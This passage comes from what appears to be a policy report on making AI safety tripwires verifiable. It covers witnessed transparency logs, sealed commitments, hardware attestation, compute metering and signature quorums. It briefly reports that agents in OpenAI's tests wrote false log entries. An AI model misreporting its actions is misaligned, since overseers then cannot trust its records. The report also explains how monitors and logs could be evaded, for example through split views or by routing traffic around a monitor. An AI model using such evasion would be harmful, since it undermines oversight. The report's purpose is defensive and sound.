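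The proofs above check a log only against its own past, so an operator can defeat them by keeping two logs. The operator could show the regulator a tree in which the model completed one attack and the public a tree in which it completed none. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so both the regulator and the public receive valid proofs. This fraud, known as a split view, can be detected only if the regulator and a member of the public compare tree heads. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a logging system for AI agents, the Certificate Transparency standard called on readers to make this comparison but left the method to later work.

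Witnesses do this comparison routinely. A witness remembers the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Once it has signed a head from the regulator's tree, it can't honestly sign a head from the public's tree. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might sign both versions. Suppose readers require signatures from k of n witnesses, and f of the witnesses are willing to sign both versions. To keep up a split view, the operator needs k signatures on each version, or 2k in total. It can collect at most n + f, so the split view is impossible if 2k is greater than n + f. When every witness is honest, two out of three is enough, and the log keeps working if one of them is offline. If one witness is the operator's ally, two out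 of three fails, since 4 is not greater than 3 + 1. Three out of four is then the smallest arrangement that prevents a split view and still works with one witness offline.

Everyone also has to use the same list of witnesses. If the regulator and the public rely on different lists, the operator can show each group of witnesses a different tree, even if every witness is honest. New witnesses add little at first, because they have no earlier tree head to compare with the current one.

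An operator can also hide a recent entry by handing out an old tree head with valid signatures. Witnesses that follow *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), include the time in their signatures, so a reader can reject a head that is too old.

Independent witnesses are scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by custodians around the world. A single team, Google's TrustFabric, operates the network, and the post says that the ecosystem needs more independent operators. For a log that binds Google DeepMind, the 15 devices should probably count as one witness that isn't independent.

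### What to log about a frontier model

The table lists the entries that a tripwire needs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Entry | Who submits it | What the public sees | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Developer | Hash and date | Testing one model and releasing another |
| Test plan, before the test | Developer and outside evaluator | Hash and plan number | Choosing the number of attempts after seeing scores |
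| Test result | Whoever ran the test | Plan number, and the score or its hash | Revising a bad result |
| Alert | Monitor | Date and category | Denying later that there was a warning |
| Override | Everyone who approved it | Names, reasons and expiry date | Unrecorded waivers |
| Refusal of access | The auditor or evaluator who was refused | Date and what they asked for | Claiming that nobody asked |
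| Change to a threshold | Developer and the party that agreed | Old and new wording | Rewording a threshold after the score |

Developers often compress or adjust a checkpoint before release, and even a tiny change gives it a new hash. Each released version therefore needs its own log entry and a record of which tested version it came from. Confirming that a data centre is running a logged version requires signed reports from the hardware.

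The auditor, the monitor and the outside evaluator must be able to submit entries without the developer's permission. If the developer ran the log, it could reject an entry recording that it had refused access. An outside organisation should therefore run the log, and submitters should use two logs with different operators, as Chrome requires for certificates. Universities, foreign AI security institutes and rival developers could act as witnesses. Rivals may be especially good witnesses because they would gain from catching a cheat. Witnesses see only hashes, not the documents behind them.

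*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a similar record for any organisation that builds or uses a language model. The record lists human decisions alongside technical events. The entry for an approval or a risk waiver includes its owner, the reasons for it, the model it covers and any conditions. The format also allows rules about order, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. Anyone could run a program to check a tripwire log for a release without a test result, a result without a plan, or an override with no expiry date.

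### Sealed commitments

Much of this material has to stay secret. A detailed test for biological weapons could help an attacker, and an evaluator's private network stops being useful once the developer has seen it. For secret material, the submitter can log a sealed commitment, which is only a hash of the document combined with a long random number. Later, the submitter gives the document and the random number to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the hashes match, the auditor knows that the document existed in exactly this form when the witnesses signed.

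The random number stops people from guessing the score. A cyber test with 60 attempts has only 61 possible scores, so without the random number anyone could hash all 61 and see which one matches. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses, which outsiders could have guessed and checked against the hashes.

In the cyberattack rule, the developer would log the checkpoint's hash and its test plan before the first attempt. The outside evaluator would log a commitment to its private network, so it couldn't swap in a harder or easier one afterwards. Each would then log its score with a commitment to the transcripts of all 60 attempts. An auditor should read every transcript, because a single complete attack meets the threshold. If the developer had doctored one transcript, a random sample of ten would miss it five times in six.

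Commitments would also improve reports that companies already publish, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports. If Anthropic logged a commitment to the full text whenever it published a redacted version, a regulator who obtained the full text years later could confirm that nobody had changed it. If Anthropic made each paragraph a separate entry in a Merkle tree, it could also reveal one paragraph and prove it came from the original.

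A developer could cheat by committing to several results and later opening only the flattering one. The rule should allow only one result per plan number, so that a second commitment is easy to spot. A developer might also claim to have lost the document. Valsorda notes that losing an original looks the same as refusing to hand over something damaging. The developer should therefore give the auditor an encrypted copy on the day it logs the commitment, and a commitment that nobody can open should count as a missed report.

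Even if entries are sealed, rivals might infer from a burst of them that a new model is nearly ready. Developers could avoid this by logging a single hash of each day's records at the same time every day, but outsiders could not then count the records.

### Audit trails and logs so far

Ojewale and colleagues have built a small working version of their audit trail, a software library that records events from ordinary training and deployment programs, with a command-line tool for entering approvals and waivers. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, forming a hash chain. An auditor checks the chain by recalculating every hash from the beginning.

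A hash chain kept only on the developer's computers is not enough for a tripwire. The developer could change record 500, recalculate every later hash and pass the check. It could also delete the last 50 records, since a shortened chain is still valid. An auditor can detect either change only with a hash saved earlier, somewhere the developer can't reach. Ojewale and colleagues mention outside timestamping and transparency services as an optional way to strengthen the record, but for a tripwire this outside record has to be compulsory.

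Several other designs from 2026 protect their records to different degrees. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents durable receipts for automated policy decisions as local evidence, with no witnesses or public log. *Right to History* (2026) applies a Merkle tree log to the actions that AI agents take on a computer. *VCT* (2026) covers conversations with language models, where an append-only log fits badly because a normal exchange can change earlier parts of the record. *NovaFabric* comes closest to what a tripwire needs, since independent witnesses sign the log of each customer's agent runs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends an append-only log for signed records of which model, rubric and prompt produced an assessment. A developer could keep the same kind of record for safety tests.

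Companies already run public logs for some AI software. Apple keeps a public append-only log of the software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle harder AI requests from its phones and computers. The user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. Developers can also sign model files with Sigstore, a free service that enters each signature in a public log so users can check where a file came from. These logs cover software and files, but a tripwire's log would also need to record test results, alerts and overrides.

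### False and missing entries

The cryptography shows that nobody has changed an entry, not that the entry was true when it was written. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people can log lies too. Who can spot a lie depends on the entry. Anyone can see that two results carry the same plan number, but only someone with access to the model, such as the outside evaluator, can tell that a score is wrong. Because entries are signed and dated, a submitter whose false entry is discovered will struggle to blame faulty memory.

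Monitors also have to read the whole log. Transparency.dev explains that if they only use the operator's search page, the operator can leave entries out of the results without the monitors knowing.

A compromised system can also write false entries, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did. If another machine had sent each entry's hash to a witnessed log within seconds, the agents could not have altered earlier entries undetected, but they could still have added false ones afterwards.

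Missing entries are harder to find, because a developer that runs a test and logs nothing leaves no trace in the tree. Numbering the developer's test runs helps a little, since a monitor who sees the log jump from 41 to 43 can ask about 42. But a run that never received a number leaves no gap. An outside evaluator could require its testing software to get a number from the log before starting a run, but this wouldn't cover tests that the developer runs with its own software.

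Two independent recorders, such as the developer and the company that owns the chips, are therefore useful because comparing their logs gives an estimate of how many runs both missed. Suppose the developer logs 200 test runs in a year, the chip owner logs 190, and 171 appear in both logs. Together they have recorded 219 different runs. The developer caught 171 of the chip owner's 190, or 90 percent. If it caught 90 percent of all runs, there were about 222 in total, so both recorders missed roughly three. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that each recorder misses runs at random, and it will be too low if the developer moves its secret tests to chips that the other recorder can't see.

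An auditor can also compare the log with bills. Suppose the chip owner charged for a million chip-hours in a month and the logged runs account for 940,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the other 60,000 hours amount to about 8.6 × 10²² operations. Training the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 6 × 10²⁵, some 700 times as much, so the gap is too small to hide a training run of that size. It is large enough to hide fourteen rounds of tests, however, since running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a full round of 60 attempts would need at most 6 × 10²¹ operations.

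Missed-report alarms go off when an entry that a rule requires by a certain date doesn't appear in time. Monitors can easily check the deadline because witnesses date their signatures. Valsorda's log issues a new tree head every day even when it has no new entries, and a tripwire log should do the same. If no new head appears, monitors know something is wrong with the log itself. An outage would cause false alarms, so a report should count as on time if it reaches either of the two logs before the deadline.

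Together, these remedies make it much harder to hide a large training run or skip a scheduled report. A developer could still run a small, unscheduled test on its own chips and keep the result to itself. The best remaining protection is probably an employee or embedded evaluator who knows about the test and can log an alert without asking permission.

### Signatures that must last for years

An investigator may need to rely on a log entry ten years after somebody made it, and the signature scheme may not stay secure that long. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the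 standards that NIST, the American standards agency, has published for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Three US agencies had already confirmed, in a statement the NSA published on 2 December, that the discoveries affect cryptography in current use. A log operator can't tell from either statement whether its own signature scheme is affected. Many witnesses sign with Ed25519, which is efficient but not secure against quantum computers, and replacing it would be prudent.

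If a signature scheme were broken, the Merkle tree would still be secure, because it depends only on the hash function. Anyone who had kept a genuine tree head could still check every entry under it. But an attacker could forge old tree heads to support an invented history. A dishonest operator could also blame a forger for two conflicting heads with valid signatures, which are normally proof of a split view.

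The operator and the witnesses must replace the signature scheme while people still trust the old signatures, but this takes little work. The newest tree head covers every earlier entry, so they only need to sign that one head with the new scheme, however long the log is. Replacing a failing hash function would take much more work, since the operator would have to rebuild the whole tree. Submitters would also have to replace their sealed commitments, because only they and their auditors hold the documents.

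Choosing the new scheme is also complicated. C2SP's specification for witness signatures recommends ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum scheme, for new systems. Its security relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic released papers with a faster quantum method for some of these problems. These papers are unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement, although Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the government's warning as a response to the papers.

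The new method does not break ML-DSA. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) says the method has an advantage only on lattices far larger than those in the standards, and advises people already using ML-DSA to change nothing yet but prepare to switch. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards. However, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers expects the attack to improve in the near future. The group recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace.

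ML-DSA-44 is the lowest of ML-DSA's three security levels. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and those at the highest level take 4,627. The extra size might matter for a busy website, but not for a tripwire log with four witnesses and a few tree heads a day. Witnesses could add a second signature from SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which depends only on hash functions. The log already relies on a hash function, so SLH-DSA wouldn't add a new kind of mathematics that might fail.

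A log can change signature schemes without interruption. Under the C2SP specification, each signature carries a label that depends on its scheme, and readers ignore labels they don't recognise. The same tree head can therefore carry both old and new signatures while readers update their software. The change should be recorded as an entry in the log, signed under both schemes and approved by more than one party. Otherwise an operator could announce a cryptographic emergency, start a new log and omit the inconvenient entries.

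## Checking the computation with hardware attestation

A transparency log can hold the hash of every model a developer has tested, but it can't show which model a data centre is running. The developer could log a safe checkpoint and serve a different one, or log a monitor and leave it switched off. Remote attestation makes both harder. A chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and a remote verifier, which might be the auditor, the regulator or an outside evaluator, checks it.

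### How a chip proves what it has loaded

Attestation takes five steps.

1. Key. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Measurement. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the piece after it, and so on. A protected register combines the hashes in order. Software can add to the register but can't reset it without restarting the machine.
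3. Challenge. The verifier sends a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. Reply. The chip signs the random number together with the contents of the register. A recording of an old reply would contain the wrong number.
5. Comparison. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the register with a list of approved values.

Suppose the register starts at 0 and uses the toy hash from the Merkle tree, which joins x and y into the last two digits of 3x + 7y. If the firmware hashes to 12, the driver to 35 and the monitor to 46, the register moves to 84, then 97, then 13. If the developer swaps in a monitor that hashes to 47, the last step gives 20 instead of 13, so the verifier knows that something in the sequence has changed.

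NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, already offers this kind of check for its recent data-centre products as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for companies that run large numbers of these chips. NVIDIA says its Remote Attestation Service confirms a chip's integrity using Reference Integrity Manifests, which list the expected measurements.

### What the verifier knows afterwards

If every check passes, the verifier knows that a device with a certified key loaded software with these hashes, in this order, and replied after she sent the challenge. That is useful but narrow. She doesn't know:

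- whether the approved software has a flaw. An intruder who takes it over while it is running leaves the start-up hashes unchanged.
- what ran between two challenges. A machine could restart with other software and then switch back, although a restart counter in the signed reply would expose this.
- what the software was given to read. A genuine monitor that receives half the traffic still passes.
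- what other machines are doing.

A developer's administrator could start the approved monitor, pass the check and then change the monitor in memory. Confidential computing makes this harder because the processor encrypts a program's memory, so even the machine's owner can't easily read or alter it. NVIDIA has sold chips with a confidential mode since its Hopper generation of 2022. However, the attestation in Fleet Intelligence applies to systems outside that mode, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *RPM Installation*. That attestation can confirm what a machine loaded, but it doesn't protect what was loaded from the owner afterwards.

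### Tying the model and the monitor to the machine

Start-up measurement usually covers only the firmware and drivers, so a tripwire needs it to cover the model's weights too. The program that loads the model should hash the weights first and add the hash to the signed reply. A model with 500 billion parameters at one byte each has 500 gigabytes of weights, which take about four minutes to hash at two gigabytes a second. The verifier can then check whether the hash matches a tested checkpoint in the log.

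The monitor needs similar treatment. The measurement should cover its program, settings and instructions, as well as its weights if it is an AI model. If the measurement covered only the program, a developer could suppress some alerts without changing the measurement by raising the score that triggers them.

A developer might also run the monitor faithfully but route the model's traffic around it. One remedy is to encrypt the model's weights and have a separate key service release the decryption key only to a machine that attests to running both the approved model server and the approved monitor. If somebody removes the monitor, the register changes, the key service withholds the key and the model can't load. The model server's measured code must also send all traffic through the monitor. This works well against an intruder or a rogue administrator, but less well against the developer, which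 trained the model and may have kept an unencrypted copy.

Attested machines could also help two parties that do not trust each other with their secrets. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that auditors could use them to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. For the cyberattack rule, the developer could load its weights, and the evaluator its private network, into one confidential machine whose software releases only the results. Both parties would have to inspect that software beforehand, and somebody would still need to read the transcripts.

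### Counting operations toward a threshold

Rules based on training computation currently depend on what developers report. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check a reported figure.

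Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training run achieves 40 percent of that maximum, a fraction called the utilisation.

- One chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- The cluster performs 20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day.
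- It reaches 10²⁵ after about 14.5 days.

The model from the earlier examples, which needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take 87 days. A tripwire could send a first notice at half the threshold, on the eighth day, to give an evaluator time to prepare. Ansari describes a similar proposal in which cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at data or code.

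An auditor with only the bills knows the number of chips and the hours but has to guess the utilisation. At 20 percent utilisation the cluster would reach the threshold in 29 days, and at 60 percent in fewer than 10. Signed readings from a meter on each chip would remove most of this uncertainty, if the rule first settles a few questions.

One question is which operations a meter should count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. If they recalculate all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in the usual estimate. A meter that counts every operation would then reach 10²⁵ operations when the usual estimate was 7.5 × 10²⁴.

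A developer could also train to just below the threshold, copy the checkpoint to another cluster and restart the count from zero. The count should therefore carry over with the checkpoint, so that a model already trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations has only 10²⁴ left before it reaches the threshold.

The safest rule for chips that report nothing is to assume they ran at full speed all day. In the example, 400 such chips would add about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day to the count, two and a half times what accurate reports would have added. The developer then gains nothing by unplugging the meters, but the auditor needs a complete list of the developer's chips, which probably has to come from the manufacturer's sales records.

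A meter's readings alone also don't show whether a chip is training a model or answering users' questions. According to Ansari, software that classifies work from signs such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only with cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested it on people who disguise their work.

### Three ways to build a meter

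The cheapest design uses counters already built into NVIDIA's H100, the main Hopper chip, that track operations, memory access and communication. The counters are meant for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat, but suitable for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

A second design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and it disables essential circuits when the allowance runs out. 10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 transistors each would add at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface.

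The third design does the checking in one separate, well-protected processor. That processor is easier to shield physically, but everything then depends on it. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

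The most fully described version of the protected processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out its parts in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

The guarantee processor checks the AI chip's activity against rules, such as a limit on training operations. Outsiders would be able to inspect its designs and software for backdoors. The processor accepts a change to the rules only when enough of the parties named in advance have signed it.

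The secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and protects it from physical interference. Evidence of tampering is enough for checking past work. But a developer who has made a promise about future work could break the enclosure openly and carry on, so enforcing the promise requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before the developer can get around the rule.

The interlock places the guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. The processor can then inspect the data directly and stop the flow if the work breaks the rule, so nobody has to trust the AI chip's own reports. Petrie and Aarne think an outside company might be able to build this by modifying the network card that connects each chip to the others. It is still unclear how much this would slow training, which matters because thousands of chips exchange data constantly during a run.

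In the counting example, the guarantee processors would identify one another, add up the operations across the cluster and attach the total to the checkpoint. When the total reached 10²⁵ operations, they could sign a notice or, under a stricter rule, block the next stage until an evaluator approved it. An auditor would not need to see the model or its data to learn that the developer had kept to the limit.

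Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large data centres by 2027, but that now looks unlikely for the full design. Building it into new chips and waiting for older chips to drop out of frontier training would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started serious work. If work began in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

A retrofitted device could be ready sooner, and a prototype that measures power from outside the chip already exists. A device plugged into a spare slot in the server could collect more information by reading the chip's memory, but NVIDIA's current confidential mode blocks outside devices from doing this. A firmware version would be ready sooner still, but it would rely on whatever security the chip already has.

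### Location verification and offline licensing

Location verification uses a chip's reply time to estimate where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. TechSpot reports an expert's view that the method can identify the country a chip is in. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers of the technique have demonstrated it on H100s.

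Offline licensing controls whether a chip works. Each signed licence identifies one chip and grants it a number of operations. The chip counts them down without a network connection and stops when they run out. At the speed in the example, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last one chip about 29 days. Each licence includes a random number from the chip, which prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. Not renewing a licence could therefore be a tripwire's response, and it would happen even if everyone involved did nothing.

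| Mechanism | What it can do | State in late 2026 | Main gap for a tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Show which software a chip loaded | On sale for recent chips | Usually leaves out the model and the monitor |
| Confidential computing | Keep the owner from altering a running program | On sale | Physical attacks |
| Metering | Count operations | Debugging counters exist; tamper-resistant meters are designs | Unlisted chips |
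| FlexHEG | Check a rule and block work that breaks it | A design with an early power-measuring prototype | Years of development and replacement |
| Location verification | Show roughly where a chip is | Demonstrated; NVIDIA's own tool is in use | Shows nothing about the computation |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip when its allowance ends | A design; a firmware version may be possible | Dangerous if one party issues every licence |

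American politicians have concentrated on location because their main worry is smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow the check to be an inspection, a signal from the chip or a "company attestation", which here means a written assurance rather than a cryptographic one. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He has nothing from them in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

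The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July the bill was expected to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. The bill was still pending on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65 percent.

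Even if it passes, the Act would do little for a tripwire at first. Companies would have to add location checks within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the bill. For workload checks, the Act would require only a study, due a year after enactment, and any resulting requirement could take another two years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the draft avoids compulsory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips. He described a similar idea in 2025, telling Reuters that he wanted to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up.

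NVIDIA has acted without waiting for Congress. It first offered Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers installed themselves. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, roughly the number in a single large training cluster.

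Both the Act and NVIDIA's requirement deal with chips abroad. A developer that trains its models in the United States could satisfy all of these rules without attesting to anything about its computation. The technology for a basic check exists, but a tripwire would need a separate law or contract that requires the developer to use it.

### The manufacturer's key and physical access

Remote attestation depends on the manufacturer's root key, which signs the certificates for all the other keys. Anyone who stole that key, or could order the manufacturer to use it, could make an ordinary computer pass for a genuine chip. NVIDIA also supplies the firmware for its chips, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that checks chips against them. It is not a neutral party, because it sells chips to the developers that a tripwire would bind.

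A tripwire can spread this risk. The auditor should run the comparison on its own computers with NVIDIA's open-source attestation software, and the manufacturer should enter its approved measurements in a public log. A server's main processor usually comes from a different company and has its own root key. If a valid reply needs signatures from both chips, a thief has to obtain both keys. An independently built guarantee processor could provide another root key. Ansari points to open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for that processor.

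The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December would be harder to fix in chips than in transparency logs, because a log operator can change its signature scheme in an afternoon, while keys and circuits inside a chip may be impossible to change. For example, the scattered security blocks would keep their public keys in permanent memory and use ECDSA, a common signature scheme that a large quantum computer could break. ECDSA may or may not be among the affected algorithms. New designs should use post-quantum signatures from the start.

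Physical access is the other basic weakness, because the developer or its cloud provider owns the building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, an attacker can sign false statements about what a machine is running. Confidential computing was designed mainly to protect customers from a dishonest or hacked cloud company, and its makers generally exclude physical attacks of this kind from their guarantees.

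Ansari argues that hardware should be required to show evidence of tampering, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on seals and inspections, because no hardware can resist every attack. Random inspections suit that standard. To hide a tenth of the operations in the example, the developer would have to tamper with about 2,000 of its 20,000 chips. If the seals reliably showed tampering, an inspector who examined 50 chips at random would miss all the altered ones about once in 200 attempts. A developer that tampered with only 20 chips would probably escape detection, but it would hide only a thousandth of the operations.

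### Hidden, divided and older computing

Attestation can show what known chips have done, but it can't rule out the existence of other chips. About 800 chips running for a year at the speed in the example would perform 10²⁵ operations. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 1.2 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building can supply. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts and be much harder to hide. Ansari suggests using electricity records and infrared images to find undeclared sites, but found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

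Research needs even less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models were developed with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight chips at the speed in the example could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so he notes that a secret project would eventually need a larger and more visible site.

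Finding an undeclared training site depends mostly on people. Scher's list of methods includes whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews and short-notice inspections. In May the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senator Warner's office (2026) says would reward people who report smuggling. A tripwire system could include similar rewards for reporting undeclared training, since electricians and chip technicians may know about a site that no meter covers.

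A developer can also divide a run among several sites so that none reaches the threshold. Four clusters of 5,000 chips would each record 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations while together completing a run of 10²⁵. A new US export rule addresses a similar tactic. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls (BIS, 2026) issued it to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted computing abroad, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip like those in the example scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips.

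A tripwire needs the same kind of clause, but the clause should add up all the computation used to train a model, even across sites that aren't linked by a network. Otherwise a developer could train at one site, carry the checkpoint to the next on a disk and claim that the sites were never connected. This is another reason to attach the count to the checkpoint.

Older chips will leave a gap in attestation for years. Fleet Intelligence can attest only chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of 2024 onward. It monitors Hopper chips, including the H100s that developers bought in large numbers, but doesn't attest them. An investigation by the research group Epoch AI, which Petrie and Aarne cite, suggests that a generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Until the older chips are no longer useful for that work, auditors will have to combine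 bills, power readings and visits for old chips with signed reports for new ones, and count any chip they can't account for as if it ran at full speed.

### Privacy, surveillance and national control

O'Gara and colleagues warn that carelessly designed reporting chips could expose trade secrets or help governments suppress legitimate activity. The usual response is to have each chip report as little as possible, such as one signed total per day. A rival could still use these totals to work out when a large training run had started, so they should go to the regulator or auditor, with only a sealed commitment in the public log. O'Gara and colleagues would also aim the mechanisms at a handful of frontier developers, leaving out startups and academics. They cite an estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023.

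The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that built-in location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems they power. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, reply that chips already transmit data about temperature and power, and that adding location would require little technical change. That reply is fair for a timing check done in software, but not for offline licensing, where a flaw or a stolen signing key could let an attacker shut down thousands of chips at once. For most tripwires, a meter that can only report is the safer choice until the hardware has been tested much more.

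Foreign customers, by contrast, fear that the US government could watch or disable computers they have paid for. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that NVIDIA sees this loss of trust as a threat to its market share, although timing checks need no backdoor. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the tool added another layer of compliance for honest buyers who had already passed screening. He would still install it if it helped them get chips.

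Supporters of location checks argue that the checks could widen access to chips, because a government that can confirm where chips are has less reason to ban sales to whole countries. O'Gara and colleagues agree, but concede that governments would need very high confidence before lifting existing controls. The argument also assumes that buyers are content to have the United States do the checking. For countries that do not want this, Petrie and Aarne propose hardware whose design everyone can inspect and whose rules no one country can change alone.

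## Dividing the power to trip, override and reset

A rule that no one country can change alone has to count signatures, and so does a tripwire that no one party can switch off. How many signatures to require depends on what they are for. People can do four things to a tripwire:

- Trip it, which starts the response.
- Override it, which cancels or delays the response.
- Reset it, which ends the response after somebody has dealt with the cause, and makes the tripwire ready to go off again.
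- Change the rule, including the threshold, the response and the list of people who may do any of this.

Mistakes in these four do different amounts of harm. A needless trip may delay a release by a few days, while a needless override may put a dangerous model into use. An override that never ends, or a reset that nobody remembers to carry out, leaves the tripwire off even though nobody decided to remove it. A single quorum for all four would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

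If an action needs k signatures out of n, then n − k + 1 parties can block it by refusing to sign. For four parties:

| Quorum | Parties needed to act | Parties needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 1 |

No single party should be able to switch off the tripwire, so any action that could disable it needs approval from at least 2 of the 4 parties. Actions the tripwire needs in order to work can require at most 3 of 4, because under a 4 of 4 rule one party could block them. Only 2 of 4 and 3 of 4 meet both limits.

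*Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how people might jointly control AI agents, also separates these decisions. In the model, an agent needs a larger margin of supporters over opponents to start than to keep running, so it doesn't switch on and off whenever one vote changes. It also needs a minimum number of supporters, so a small group can't win just because few others took part. For a tripwire, the larger starting margin suggests that restarting an agent after a stop should require more agreement than keeping it running.

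### The two-person rule

The two-person rule, which the US military applies to nuclear weapons, forbids anyone to perform a critical act alone. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another control centre to do the same.

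The rule constrains the crews but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The officers check that the order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. A company can have the same gap. Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a waiver, but they count as a single party for the design goal because they belong to the same company.

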